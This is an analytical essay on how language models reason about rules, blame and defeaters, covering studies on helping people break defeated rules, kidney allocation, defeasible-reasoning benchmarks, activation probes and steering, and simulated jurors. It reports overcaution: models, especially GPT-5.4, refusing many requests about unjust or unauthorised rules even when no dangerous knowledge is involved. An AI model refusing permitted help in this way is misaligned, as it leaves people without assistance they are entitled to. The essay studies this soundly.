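The four families differ in how the rule is defeated. Illegitimate authority typically cancels a rule, while a justified exception typically outweighs it. If a flight attendant with no authority over passengers' photos orders someone to delete them, the order gives the passenger no reason to obey, because the attendant's authority is an enabler and it is missing. The parent rushing to hospital still has a reason to keep to the speed limit, which is why she should slow down at crossings, but her child's life outweighs that reason.

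A model that responded to this difference might help more readily when a rule is cancelled, because the rule then no longer counts against breaking it. The results fit this pattern. Of the 18 configurations, 17 helped more often in cases of illegitimate authority than in cases of justified exception, and the other helped equally often in both. Claude Opus 4.6 helped in 54% of the illegitimate-authority cases and 29% of the exceptions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro helped in 58% and 32%.

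Models engaged with the defeating fact about equally often in all four families, between 56% and 59% of the time on average. If engagement indicates recognition, this counts against Pattison and colleagues' suggestion that models may find it easier to recognise that an authority is illegitimate than that a rule is unjust or unfairly applied. The difference between families would then arise later, in what models do with the fact.

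The comparison is still only weak evidence that models distinguish cancelling from outweighing, because the families don't cleanly separate the two. A junta's curfew may keep people safe, which is a separate reason to stay indoors. The illegitimate-authority family also includes censorship by an elected government, although a bad law from an elected government counts as defective content under the researchers' own definition.

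The other families are just as mixed. A pointless ban on red clothing arguably gives nobody a reason to comply, whereas a legitimate government's unjust law may keep some authority that its injustice outweighs. Some of the unfairly applied rules are impossible to follow, and a rule gives no reason to follow it if nobody can. But a permit rule that a city enforces against only one vendor may still be a good rule. Even the justified exceptions include a parent who wants to take a child's motorised wheelchair into a park that bans vehicles. The ban was never meant for wheelchairs, so it probably gives the parent no reason that would need to be outweighed.

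The families also differ in ways unrelated to defeat. Only 128 cases involve illegitimate authority, and none of those concern landlords, clubs or housing associations, which appear in the other families. The kinds of help people ask for may also differ, and some are more dangerous to give.

### Other reasons to refuse

Whether a rule binds someone is a separate question from whether a model should help her break it. A locksmith might agree that a landlord had no right to lock out a tenant and still decline to teach a stranger on the phone how to open the door. The locksmith can't check the stranger's story, and the stranger could use the lesson elsewhere. The landlord's lack of authority removes one reason against entering the flat, but not the locksmith's reasons for caution.

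Some of the models' refusals look like this. In one case, a doctor objects to a new rule that makes hospitals record every patient's immigration status in a database shared with immigration officers, and asks how to keep separate records that would avoid the reporting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined, partly because duplicate records can lead to medication errors and missed allergy warnings. Those dangers are real even if the reporting rule has no moral force.

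About three in four of the refusals that engaged with the defeating fact also mentioned a separate harm of this kind. Only about 9% of all answers engaged with the fact and then refused without mentioning such a harm, though the share was higher for every version of GPT-5.4, at 13% to 25%.

That 9% is probably too low, because human reviewers found that GPT-5.4 too readily labelled answers as citing separate harms. One of the paper's examples has this problem. A pregnant woman lives in a community where the men eat first and the women get only broth, and she asks how to put some food aside. The model called the rule unfair and suggested medical help and advocacy, but didn't help her put food aside. GPT-5.4 labelled the answer as citing a separate harm, the danger of weight loss to her and the baby. But that danger comes from obeying the rule, so it is a reason to help her.

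GPT-5.4 also overcounted engagement, and the definition of engagement was already broad. An answer counted if it treated the rule's authority as an open question, even if it then upheld the rule. A model might consider whether a housing association can apply a new rule to a fence that was already standing, and decide that it can. If the model then refuses to help, it has acted on its judgment, even if that judgment is mistaken. The 57.5% therefore includes some models that rejected the defeater as well as models that accepted it.

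The counts of help and refusal are more reliable, since the reviewers agreed with GPT-5.4 almost perfectly on them. But "refusal" covers any answer that left the person unable to do what she had asked, including one that sent her to a good lawyer. The researchers also had the requests worded so that no legitimate alternative would satisfy them, whereas outside the experiment some people would welcome a referral to a lawyer.

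The risk of revealing dangerous information explains part of the pattern. An automated check flagged requests for which a full answer would contain information useful for serious harm elsewhere, such as how to defeat a security system. About 56% of the answers about defeated rules were responses to flagged requests. Lazar later described the study's cases as involving no prospect of harm if the model helped, which is hard to reconcile with this result.

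| | Helped, defeated rules | Helped, controls |
|---|---|---|
| Requests with dangerous knowledge | 12.0% | 2.8% |
| Other requests | 40.4% | 7.1% |

Models refused about 60% of the requests about defeated rules even when no dangerous knowledge was involved, which is the study's strongest evidence for the view. The view fits some developers' models much better than others. On these safer requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro helped 64% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 half the time, but GPT-5.4 with reasoning helped only 19% of the time. Lazar blames the training that models receive after they learn to predict text, particularly OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour, which he thinks make them too deferential to authority.

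The safer cases also show that models act on defeaters to some extent, since they helped nearly six times as often in these cases as in the controls. But an additive judge could produce the same result. If it gave a large negative weight to any request to get round a rule and a smaller positive weight to words like "discriminates" or "retroactively", it would help more often when a rule is unjust but still refuse most of the time. We can't rule this out because the controls and the defeated cases are different stories, so no pair has the same rule and request and differs only in whether the rule deserves obedience.

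### Responsibility and the last kidney

A study of medical decisions seems to show a similar gap. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave 12 models, in 19 configurations, cases from an earlier study of people's judgments. Two patients need the same kidney. They are alike except that Patient B smoked, drank heavily or took drugs, which can damage the kidneys. Patient B has since stopped and has the same prospects as Patient A.

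In a first set of cases, models and people gave almost the same average rating of Patient B's responsibility for the unhealthy behaviour (4.43 and 4.42 out of 5). When asked in a second set of cases who should get the kidney, 67.6% of people chose Patient A, but the models chose to decide at random 82.6% of the time. Some of that preference came from asking a model about many versions of the case in one conversation. When each question was asked in a separate conversation, random choice fell to 64%, still a majority.

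Patient B's fault may be an attenuator, like the woman's fault in Dancy's example. Each patient's need is a reason to give that patient the kidney, and the two needs are equal. If Patient B's past behaviour weakened the reason to treat him even slightly, there would be more reason to give the kidney to Patient A. Most people judged as if his behaviour did weaken it. A model that chooses at random either treats the reason as keeping its full strength or treats fault as something doctors shouldn't take into account.

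The models' other answers suggest that this was their considered position. When asked whether it would be unfair to decide on the basis of Patient B's behaviour, they gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9 for people. Hosseini and colleagues also collected explanations from five configurations. In 279 trials, a model rated Patient B highly responsible but still chose at random. In 97% of these, its explanation acknowledged his responsibility and then appealed to fairness or equal treatment.

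The explanations are weaker evidence than that percentage implies, because a program sorted them by keywords, and a model that has just chosen a lottery will naturally use words like "fair" and "equal". Still, together with the unfairness ratings, they make it unlikely that the models forgot their judgment of responsibility when they chose. Many philosophers and doctors also think that past fault shouldn't affect who gets treatment, and someone who holds that view and tosses a coin is acting on it. The study therefore shows a moral disagreement between the models and most of the human participants, and gives little support to the claim that models fail to act on what they recognise.

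The models' choices were also partly connected to their judgments of responsibility. The researchers varied whether Patient B could have known that the behaviour endangered his kidneys. When he knew, the models' average rating of his responsibility for the kidney failure was 5.07 out of 7. When he didn't know and had no easy way to find out, it was 2.08. People's ratings hardly changed with what he knew. The share of the models' choices that favoured Patient A fell from 24.2% when he knew to 7.5% when he didn't. A few models account for most of the choices in favour of Patient A, so the drop is stronger evidence about those models than about the rest.

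The models also chose more readily when they had grounds other than fault. In an earlier kidney study that Hosseini and colleagues discuss, the patients differed in age, dependants and general health, and models rarely opted for a coin toss. In the newer study, they seem to have avoided choosing on the basis of fault in particular.

### Exceptions to rules about invented objects

If models also fail to act on defeaters in cases with no moral content, safety training and moral principles can't be the whole explanation. The relevant skill is defeasible reasoning, which means drawing conclusions that later information can overturn. *Thinking Like a Skeptic* (Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues, 2020) presented the first collection of such inferences in ordinary language. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tests the skill with invented words so that models can't rely on prior knowledge.

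The model might first read that the Zibber is a tool and that tools are generally made of titanium, and then answer whether the Zibber is made of titanium. It then receives further facts one at a time, such as that the Zibber is an exception to the rule, or that it is red, which is irrelevant. After each fact, the model answers the original question again with "yes", "no" or "unknown", and labels the fact as strengthening the conclusion, weakening it or having no effect. A program works out the correct answers from the formal structure of the rules.

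Sadhu and colleagues looked at cases where a model had been answering "yes" and a new fact defeated the conclusion. In 95.4% of these cases, GPT-5-mini said that the fact weakened the conclusion, but it gave the correct new answer in only 20.3%. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 85.1% and 14.9%. The researchers describe these models as knowing the effect of the new fact without letting it change their answer.

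The result could also mean that the model misjudged how the fact bears on the conclusion. A fact can weaken a conclusion without overturning it, and the test gave the model no option for a fact that cancels the support altogether. A model that took "the Zibber is an exception" for an attenuator would classify it as weakening the conclusion and still answer "yes". Its two answers would be consistent, but it would have mistaken a fact that cancels the support for one that only reduces it, which is the same mistake as thinking that a threat makes a promise slightly less binding. The moral version of the test would need to ask whether the threat leaves the promise with any force, as well as whether it counts against keeping the promise.

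GPT-5-mini can let one fact block another. In a different part of the test, the rules concern kinds and sub-kinds, and a new fact may be that a sub-kind lacks a property of the broader kind. The model revised its answer correctly more than 99% of the time in that part. It failed only on the chains of general rules, which also included disputes between sources and misleading distractions. Anyone who makes the general claim that a model can't act on defeaters would have to explain why this one succeeds with one sort of exception and fails with another.

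The order of the questions also matters. When the researchers asked about the new fact's effect before the main question instead of after it, Gemma-4-31B's rate of correctly identifying a weakening fact fell from 97.0% to 26.4%, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 80.3% to 41.4%. One small model improved, but only because it had scored zero before. For most of the models in this comparison, then, recognising a fact's effect partly depended on having just answered the main question, and was not knowledge they already had and then ignored.

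Llama-3.1-70B also made an error that we would expect if the additive view were correct. When a conclusion had already been defeated, the correct answer was that a further negative-sounding fact had no effect. In 83.9% of these cases, the model classified the fact as weakening the conclusion, apparently because it sounded negative.

Extended reasoning almost removed the problem in the one model that Sadhu and colleagues tested both with and without it. Without reasoning, Qwen3-32B was 67 percentage points more accurate on facts that supported its current answer than on facts that defeated it. With reasoning, the difference was about 1 point. But reasoning does not always fix the problem, since GPT-5-mini is also a reasoning model and still has it. The researchers did not test people on the same conversations, and all the models they tested are older than today's leading ones.

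Reasoning had no such benefit in the moral studies. GPT-5.4 helped with 9.7% of the requests about defeated rules when it reasoned and 9.9% when it didn't. In the kidney cases, models that could run in either mode chose at random 88.0% of the time with reasoning and 81.5% without. If refusing and choosing at random came from losing track of an exception, extra reasoning should have made both less common. It didn't, which suggests that these models were following a fairly settled policy about what to help with or what to count. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models, but it favours Lazar's explanation of the refusals over a purely logical one.

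## Duress, intention and duty in models' judgments of blame

The three views differ about what happens inside a model, but most of the evidence for them so far comes from models' answers. If a model blames a coerced person less, it may have treated freedom from coercion as a condition on blame, or it may have subtracted some blame because of the coercion. When a model's internal workings are public, researchers can also check whether it represents coercion separately from intention or duty, and whether changing that representation changes the verdict.

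Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, did both. They took five factors from psychological theories of blame, including the path model:

- Intention: the person did the act deliberately, whether or not they wanted the outcome.
- Voluntariness: the person acted freely, without coercion, strong pressure or orders.
- Foreknowledge: the person knew what might happen, or should have known.
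- Controllability: the person could in practice have prevented the harm.
- Obligation: the person had a duty to prevent it.

The benchmark has 7,639 questions in English and Chinese. About five-eighths are about stories built from templates, and the rest are about conflicts adapted from an internet forum. Separate questions ask how far someone should be held responsible and how far they should be blamed, with possible answers of "no", "low", "medium" and "high". Two experts in social psychology answered each question independently, and the benchmark includes only the questions they agreed on.

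### Blame in a chain of command

In one story, a general orders an artillery strike on either of two abandoned buildings during an exercise and lets a platoon leader choose which. The general doesn't know that workers are cleaning building A. The platoon leader knows but orders a strike on A, and the soldier who receives the order knows too. The strike injures the workers.

All three acted intentionally in the study's sense, because each meant to do what they did. They differed in what they knew and how freely they acted. The general acted freely, but not knowing about the workers is an excuse unless a careful general would have checked. The platoon leader was ordered to strike but could choose the building, so the orders don't excuse choosing A. The soldier was ordered to strike A itself, which is some excuse, though perhaps a weak one for someone who knew that people were inside.

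Subtracting a fixed amount of blame for "acted under orders" would excuse the platoon leader as much as the soldier. It would also reduce blame by the same amount for a soldier who knew nothing about the workers, even though that soldier's ignorance would already leave little blame for the order to excuse.

Of the 32 models that Yu and colleagues tested, Grok-4.3 agreed with the experts most, choosing the same level 58% of the time. Its ranking of the people in each story had an average correlation of 0.627 with the experts' ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Most models did much worse. On responsibility, the average model matched the experts 43% of the time, barely more often than a rule that always gave the most common answer (41%).

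The models matched the experts' exact level slightly more often on responsibility than on blame, but they ranked people better on blame. Grok-4.3's correlation with the experts differed most between the two questions in chains of command. On responsibility, it was 0.665 in stories without supervisors or commanders and only 0.320 in chains of command, while on blame it fell from 0.757 to about 0.65. The sharper drop on responsibility might be due to the word "responsible", which can mean being in charge as well as being answerable for a harm. Unclear cases don't explain it, since the experts agreed well with each other about chains of command.

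The kidney cases also show why it helps to ask several questions. Hosseini and colleagues found that models without reasoning matched people on a patient's responsibility for smoking or drinking, but held the patient less responsible than people did for the disease that followed.

The benchmark tests duress only indirectly. In every template, a person's role determines whether they acted voluntarily, so no pair of stories shows the same soldier with and without an order. The constraint in these stories is also a superior's order, in a company, an army or a gunman's gang, not a threat. A person under orders may be freer to refuse than someone at gunpoint.

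Yu and colleagues also tested a hand-written rule that relies partly on conditions. It received the correct values of the five factors and assigned responsibility only if the person could have prevented the harm. It matched the experts on just 34% of the responsibility questions and 47% of the blame questions. These scores are weak evidence against using conditions, because the rule treated any factor that a story left unspecified as absent. Nearly half of the questions had no value for voluntariness, so the rule assumed that the people in them had not acted freely. Vorobej's correction to Dancy implies that we shouldn't assume duress when a story doesn't mention it.

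### Reading a factor from a model's activations

To look for the five factors inside models, Yu and colleagues used five small open ones with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their tool was a linear probe, a simple formula that tries to read a fact about the story from the model's activations. For voluntariness, the steps are:

1. The model reads a story and a question and writes out its reasoning. The researchers record the activations at one layer just before the model gives its answer.
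2. They label this list of numbers 1 if the person acted freely and 0 if not.
3. After many stories, a program finds a weight for each position in the list, so that the weighted sum tends to be high for lists labelled 1 and low for lists labelled 0.
4. The researchers test the probe on stories that it was not trained on.

The probe's estimate of the probability that the person acted freely is

*p* = σ(*w* · *z* + *b*)

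where *z* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose there were only two activations, 1.5 and 0.5, with weights 2 and −1 and a constant of −1. The sum would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which σ turns into about 0.82.

Probes for intention and obligation approached 90% in the three larger models on the study's measure, where guessing would score 50%. Scores for voluntariness varied more from model to model. The probes worked even before the models wrote out their reasoning, scoring slightly higher on average with activations from the end of the prompt (73.8%) than with those from just before the answer (71.1%).

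A successful probe shows that some information is present, but it may not be the information the researchers were looking for. For the template stories, they trained each probe on seven kinds of event and tested it on an eighth, so that it couldn't rely on familiar details such as shells or spilled metal. But a probe trained on the company and army stories could still succeed on the gunman story by detecting which character is a subordinate, because subordinates are the people under orders in all three. The high scores for obligation have the same weakness, since role also determines obligation in the templates. The result for intention is more convincing because intention varies within 8 of the 11 templates.

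A model may also contain information that has little effect on what it does. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a probe's predictions of how settled a model was on its next action correlated at 0.77 with the actual values. Yet when the researchers pushed the activations towards a particular action, the model switched to it in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as after a random push. Other interventions might have worked, but the result shows why researchers need to test a factor's influence separately from whether the model represents it.

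### Changing the factor and watching the verdict

A probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. Moving the activations along the voluntariness direction makes the probe more confident that the person acted freely. Yu and colleagues took the direction for each factor, removed most of what it shared with the probes for the other factors, and scaled it to a length of 1. Just before the model gave its answer, they changed its activations to

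*z*′ = *z* ± 8*v*

where *v* is the direction. If the model's original answer was "medium", a push towards acting freely should raise it to "high", and a push the other way should lower it. If the answer was already "high", they tested only the downward push. A question counted as a success only if every push they tried on it had the predicted effect.

To pass the test at a given layer, a factor needed successes on significantly more than half of the questions. The push also had to beat a random push of the same size and a push based on a probe trained with scrambled labels.

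Intention and obligation passed in all five models, for both responsibility and blame, at 60% and 80% of the way through the layers. At 60%, the other three factors passed in only 13 of 30 combinations of factor, model and question. Voluntariness, the factor closest to duress, passed at some middle layer in every model. In DeepSeek-R1-1.5B it passed for both questions at both depths, but in the other models the result depended more on the layer and the question.

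A factor can fail this test and still have some influence, since a push that had the predicted effect on 45% of questions would not pass. Voluntariness also had the fewest labelled questions, which may have made its direction less accurate. The results are therefore good evidence that intention and duty can affect these models' verdicts separately, but the evidence that voluntariness can do so is patchier.

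### Telling a gate from a weight

The interventions tested whether blame moved in the predicted direction, which would happen with either a gate or a weight. Suppose, for simplicity, that an order completely excuses the soldier in the artillery story. One judge treats acting freely as a weight, adding 2 points of blame if the soldier knew about the workers and 2 if he or she acted freely. Another treats it as a gate, giving 4 points for knowing, but only if the soldier acted freely.

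| Soldier | Blame from the adding judge | Blame from the gating judge |
|---|---|---|
| Knew, acted freely | 4 | 4 |
| Knew, under orders | 2 | 0 |
| Didn't know, acted freely | 2 | 0 |
| Didn't know, under orders | 0 | 0 |

If the soldier knew about the workers, changing "under orders" to "acted freely" raises blame for both judges. If he didn't know, the change still adds 2 points for the adding judge but nothing for the gating judge, who counts freedom only when the soldier knew. Yu and colleagues combined all the questions into one count of successes, so their test can't show this difference. They acknowledge that their predictions are "conditional tendencies, not universal additive rules".

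Even a factor unrelated to the case can raise blame as predicted. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that when models reasoned before answering, steering them towards anger tended to make them assign more blame and harsher punishment. Anger has a similar effect on people.

To tell a gate from a weight, researchers would need to change two factors separately and together. They could start with the soldier who knew and acted freely, then weaken the model's representation of knowledge alone, freedom alone, and both together. For the adding judge, each change alone removes 2 points and both together remove 4. For the gating judge, either change alone removes all 4 points, so making both changes has no further effect.

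The arithmetic behind this is simple, and *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) applies it to interventions on networks. If part of a network multiplies *x* by *y*, and researchers add *d* to *x* and *e* to *y*, the result is

(*x* + *d*)(*y* + *e*) = *xy* + *dy* + *ex* + *de*

The last term appears only when both changes happen together, and it would be missing if the network added *x* and *y*. Language models multiply some of their internal values, especially in the attention mechanism that combines information from different words, so their design doesn't rule out a gate.

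In a study of another task, *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) examined how words in a prompt influence a model's answer and found that the effects of three groups of components were almost additive. Adding up their separate effects explained 57.2% of the variation in the results, and allowing for every interaction between the groups raised this only to 57.8%.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) found a clear interaction between two blocks of GPT-2 small, an early language model, on a task that involves choosing a later year than the one given. Disabling one block lowered the model's preference for correct answers by 0.374, and disabling the other lowered it by 0.517. Disabling both lowered it by 1.107, well above the sum of the separate effects (0.891), because the blocks overlapped in function and each partly made up for the loss of the other.

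In that experiment the joint effect was larger than the sum of the separate effects, whereas a gate would make it smaller. But a smaller joint effect wouldn't prove there was a gate, because it also occurs when one block passes information to the next.

A more precise test would be an interchange intervention, which copies the part of the activations that represents one factor from one story into another. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of explaining models, uses such swaps to check whether a model follows a proposed causal structure. Because the relevant information may be spread over many activations, the method in *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) rotates the activations so that a known subset of coordinates carries the factor, swaps that subset, and rotates them back.

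Researchers could copy "acted freely" into two stories about a soldier under orders, one who knew about the workers and one who didn't. With a gate, blame should rise only for the soldier who knew, whereas with a weight it should rise for both. Copying in this direction also helps because blame can't fall for a soldier the model already rates as blameless.

The model also produced the copied activations itself, whereas a push along a direction may create a state that the model never enters when it reads a story. This concern also applies to Sauter and Schirmer's steering vectors. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) investigates whether a vector that successfully changes an answer also recreates a state the model would naturally use.

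### Moral content, other norms and cue words

A push along the intention direction could also raise blame simply by making the model judge everything more harshly. Liga, Yu and Magnini's (2026) study of 14 open models, *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, suggests that this is a real possibility. They investigated whether supposedly moral components respond to moral content, to evaluation by any standard, or to a cue word such as "morally".

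The study used 227 pairs of short phrases that differ in a few words. One moral pair is "comforting" or "mocking" a crying child at the playground, and one etiquette pair is "greeting" or "avoiding" the host at a party. Other pairs concern prudence, taste or sound reasoning, or describe things without judging anyone's conduct. Five annotators had checked the pairs without knowing the intended categories. The models completed each phrase both with "is morally" added and with only "is" added.

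The researchers had already located ten attention heads in each model that influenced its moral answers. An attention head is a component that brings in information from earlier words. To measure a head's effect, they ran the model on the worse phrase but copied in that head's output from the better phrase, and recorded how far the verdict moved. They then calculated each head's share by dividing its effect by the total effect of all the heads.

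The ten heads seem to serve evaluation in general rather than specialise in morality. Their share was the same on moral pairs as on pairs about manners or prudence when the prompt included "morally" (a ratio of 1.00), and slightly smaller on moral pairs when it didn't (0.90). Disabling the heads removed roughly a fifth of the models' preference for the better phrase on moral pairs, and a slightly larger fraction on the other pairs.

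They also contribute when nobody's conduct is in question. When the word "morally" was absent, their share was as large for winning or losing a raffle as for good or bad manners. This could be a problem for judgments of blame, which depend on the difference between doing something bad and having something bad happen to you.

The cue word mattered most for features, patterns of activation that a separate program extracts from a model. Earlier searches had found features that were more active on moral prompts than on neutral ones. But these features were almost as active on "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" and nearly inactive on moral phrases without "morally". A researcher who tested them only on sentences about morality could easily have concluded that they represented moral content.

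The models did represent which standard applied. When they had to complete "is a matter of", their likeliest answer matched the standard that the annotators had chosen between 81% and 92% of the time. In seven of the eight models tested, removing the direction linked to moral words reduced the preference for the better moral phrase by 2% to 11%, and had less effect on other phrases. Information specific to morality therefore has a small influence.

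Liga and colleagues found that adding a single direction, computed from non-moral pairs, shifted moral, non-moral and descriptive verdicts in all 14 models. The probe directions for intention and duty may contain some of this general evaluation, because both factors are associated with more blame. Removing what the five probes share should reduce the problem, but the random and scrambled-label controls don't rule it out. A further control would be to add the intention direction while the model rates a poor harvest. If that rating also fell, the direction would represent more than intention.

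The study does not test for gates, since no pair includes a fact that cancels a reason. We would expect shared heads to do the evaluation if models add up how good or bad each detail is, but a model could also apply conditions first and send the result to the same heads.

### Justification and remorse before simulated jurors

A defendant in court can offer both a justification and remorse, and the two should affect the verdict differently. In one invented case, a woman says that her partner came at her with a bottle before she stabbed him, and that she is sorry beyond words. Of these two claims, only the first could justify the stabbing, as self-defence.

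Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models play jurors with a range of backgrounds and political views. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 disputed criminal cases and the defendants' statements, and a practising lawyer reviewed them. The models gave verdicts with and without the statements, making 432,000 decisions. Wu scored the severity of each verdict from 0 to 15. Acquittals scored 0, including those based on complete self-defence or duress.

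The statements left about 70% to 80% of decisions unchanged in most models. On average, they made verdicts harsher in 15 of the 20 models, though the average change never exceeded 0.6 points in either direction. DeepSeek's models tended to give remorseful defendants more lenient verdicts, while Grok-4.3 gave them harsher ones, often with the comment that a regretful defendant had admitted the act.

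Treating remorse as an admission is different from giving it moral weight. An apology for a stabbing is evidence if the jury doesn't know who held the knife, but it proves little if nobody disputes that the defendant did it. Self-criticism in forum posts led models to blame the narrator more, and Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest a similar explanation, that the models treated it as honest disclosure.

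Most models were more lenient when the defendant's background matched the juror's politics, and this effect was more consistent than that of remorse or emotional appeal. This is bias if the model is meant to be fair. But the instructions told each model that the background of the juror it was playing might affect the decision, so the result may partly reflect good role-play.

Wu also tested whether emotional appeal and remorse work separately or in combination. The first analysis added up their effects, and the second included products of the factors. The product of emotion and remorse was linked to more lenient verdicts in 17 of the 20 models, significantly so in eight. This is some evidence that those eight models do not simply add the two effects together. Wu's conclusion that either one can backfire by itself is less secure, because in the formula as written, the coefficient for remorse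 alone describes a statement with an emotion score of 0, and the lowest possible score was 1.

The analysis can't compare remorse with justification because the lawyer rated the statements only for emotional force and remorse. Justification appears only in the jurors' reasons. In one case, a defendant had concealed a murder weapon. A juror played by Gemini 3 Flash convicted her without her statement, but acquitted her after she explained that she was protecting her family from retaliation.

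Twelve people who judged 25 of the cases gave similar reasons. When a statement made them more lenient, they most often said they accepted a justification, sometimes along with feeling sympathy for the defendant. When it made them harsher, they most often said they took remorse as a sign of guilt. Such explanations are only a rough guide to what changed a verdict, as the federal judges' written reasons showed in the war-crimes experiment. Comparing statements that contain the same threat, with and without the apology, would show more directly whether the threat or the remorse changed the verdict.

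## How sets of contrasted cases could tell the roles apart

Suppose a model rates how wrong it was for a woman to take a man's car without asking. A researcher adds a fact to the story, and the rating falls from 4 to 2. The new fact may have given her a reason to take the car, or it may have weakened the reason not to. The two ratings fit both explanations, as would the ratings from any other contrastive case pair (two descriptions that differ in one morally relevant fact).

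Researchers can separate the explanations with a crossed case set, which varies two or more facts in every combination. No published study seems to include one that covers reasons, conditions and intensifiers together, but the design is simple and several existing tests contain parts of it.

### Crossing a fact with the harm

In the simplest set, researchers also vary how much the owner suffers. In the low-harm version he has to walk to the shops, and in the high-harm version he misses a job interview. Suppose a model rates taking the car 4 for wrongness when the harm is low and 8 when it is high. The researchers then add one more fact to both versions. The ratings in the table are made up, on the assumption that everything that counts against taking the car forms one objection that grows with the harm.

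| Added fact | Low harm | High harm | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| She had to get a neighbour to a doctor (opposing reason worth 3) | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| He had a spare car but couldn't be bothered to fetch it (attenuator that halves the objection) | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| He had freely agreed to lend it (disabler) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The neighbour and the spare car both lower the average rating from 6 to 3, so only the gap between the low-harm and high-harm ratings distinguishes them. The neighbour is an opposing reason and lowers both ratings by the same amount, which leaves the gap at 4. The spare car is an attenuator and halves both ratings, which reduces the gap to 2. If the owner has freely agreed, the objection is gone and it no longer matters how much he needed the car.

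Let *H* be 1 if the harm is high and 0 if it is low, and let *F* be 1 if the story includes the added fact and 0 if it doesn't. Then

rating = 4 + 4*H* + *bF* + *cHF*

where *b* is the fact's effect when the harm is low, and *c* is the further effect it has when the harm is high. Statisticians call *c* an interaction. It equals the gap with the fact minus the gap without it, which is 0 for the neighbour, −2 for the spare car and −4 for consent. An additive judge must have a *c* of 0, whatever its weights are. Dividing the two gaps instead of subtracting them gives the combined gate and multiplier from the earlier formula: 1, 0.5 and 0.

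An intensifier widens the gap between ratings, but testers also need a case with no reason for it to intensify. Suppose a model rates the reason to help a woman at 0 if she needs nothing, 2 if she has dropped her shopping and 4 if she has sprained her ankle, with other people nearby each time. If being the only person there to help doubles the reason, the ratings become 0, 4 and 8. If it is an extra reason worth 3, they become 3, 5 and 7. The ratings for the dropped shopping are too close to distinguish the two roles clearly (4 and 5), so testers need the case where the woman needs nothing, which an intensifier should leave at 0. The story should also include an innocent explanation for the empty street, such as the early hour, because a reader may otherwise take it as a hint of danger, which would itself be a reason to help.

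### Consent obtained by a threat

If the woman got the owner's agreement by threatening him, his agreement no longer removes the objection. Researchers can test for this second-order effect by varying three facts in every combination: whether he agreed, whether she threatened him, and how much harm he suffered. Threatening someone is also wrong in itself. If that wrong counts for 5 points and the scale has no upper limit, a judge who handles consent correctly gives these ratings.

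| | Low harm | High harm |
|---|---|---|
| He refused, no threat | 4 | 8 |
| He agreed, no threat | 0 | 0 |
| He refused despite a threat | 9 | 13 |
| He agreed because of a threat | 9 | 13 |

A rise from 0 to 9 when the threat enters the story proves little, because an additive judge would also become harsher. The useful comparison is between the last two rows. His agreement lowers the ratings by 4 and 8 when there is no threat, but should not lower them at all when there is one. An additive judge that takes off 6 for agreement would give 3 and 7 in the last row, treating the extorted agreement as a large point in her favour.

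The set can also identify a judge that lets agreement cancel the objection however she obtained it. Without a threat, agreement shrinks the gap between low and high harm by 4. With a threat, it should not shrink the gap at all. The difference between these effects, 4, is the three-way interaction. If a judge always lets agreement cancel the objection, the gap shrinks by 4 in both cases and the three-way interaction is 0, as it is for an additive judge.

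A model might pass by reacting to the word "threat", so some stories should contain a threat that has no bearing on the agreement. Following Chwang's contract example, the woman could force a passer-by to deliver her request to the owner, who knows about this and freely agrees, so his agreement counts in full. In another version, she threatens the owner with a gun, but he knows it is a toy, finds the performance funny and lends her the car because he likes her. These details should make his agreement valid again, but a model that counts menacing details is unlikely to become more lenient when the story mentions a gun.

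### Separate questions about wrongness and blame

When someone threatens the woman herself to make her take the car, the threat may justify what she does, excuse it, or partly do both. A tester can separate these effects by asking how wrong it was to take the car and, in a separate conversation, how much she is to blame. In the next table, a wrongness rating below zero means the reasons favour taking the car. Blame equals any wrongness left after any justification, reduced by any excuse.

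| What the threat does | Wrongness, low and high harm | Blame, low and high harm |
|---|---|---|
| There is no threat | 4, 8 | 4, 8 |
| Gives her a reason worth 6 | −2, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Halves her blame | 4, 8 | 2, 4 |
| Does both | −2, 2 | 0, 1 |

In the low-harm case, a fall in blame from 4 to 0 could come from a justification or from a complete excuse, and the wrongness ratings distinguish the two. A threat that only justifies is harder to separate from one that also excuses, because their blame ratings differ here by a single point (2 versus 1). They would be easier to tell apart if the harm were more serious. If taking the car were worth 16 points, the threat would leave wrongness at 10 in both cases, but blame would be 10 if the threat only justified and 5 if it also excused.

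Two other facts make the threat easier to interpret. An honest mistake, such as thinking his car is her own identical one, excuses her but gives her no reason to take his. The neighbour's need for a doctor is a reason to take the car, not an excuse. If a model lowers wrongness and blame by the same amount in both cases, it probably isn't distinguishing wrongness from blame. Ordinary people wouldn't produce exactly the pattern in the table either, because in Cushman's experiments a person's beliefs strongly affected judgments of wrongness as well as blame.

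### Floors, ceilings and uneven scales

Most rating scales have a minimum and a maximum, and these limits can make one role look like another. On a scale from 0 to 10, an opposing reason worth 6 should lower the original ratings of 4 and 8 to −2 and 2, but the model can only answer 0 and 2. The gap halves, as if the reason were an attenuator. An opposing reason worth 8 gives 0 and 0, just as consent does. At the other end, an intensifier that doubles the objection should give 8 and 16, but the model can only answer 8 and 10, so the gap shrinks from 4 to 2 instead of growing to 8.

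A scale that runs from "clearly wrong" through zero to "clearly the right thing to do" removes the floor. A third level of harm also helps, because if taking the car had a weight of 12, an opposing reason with a weight of 8 would reduce the total to 4, while consent would still reduce it to 0.

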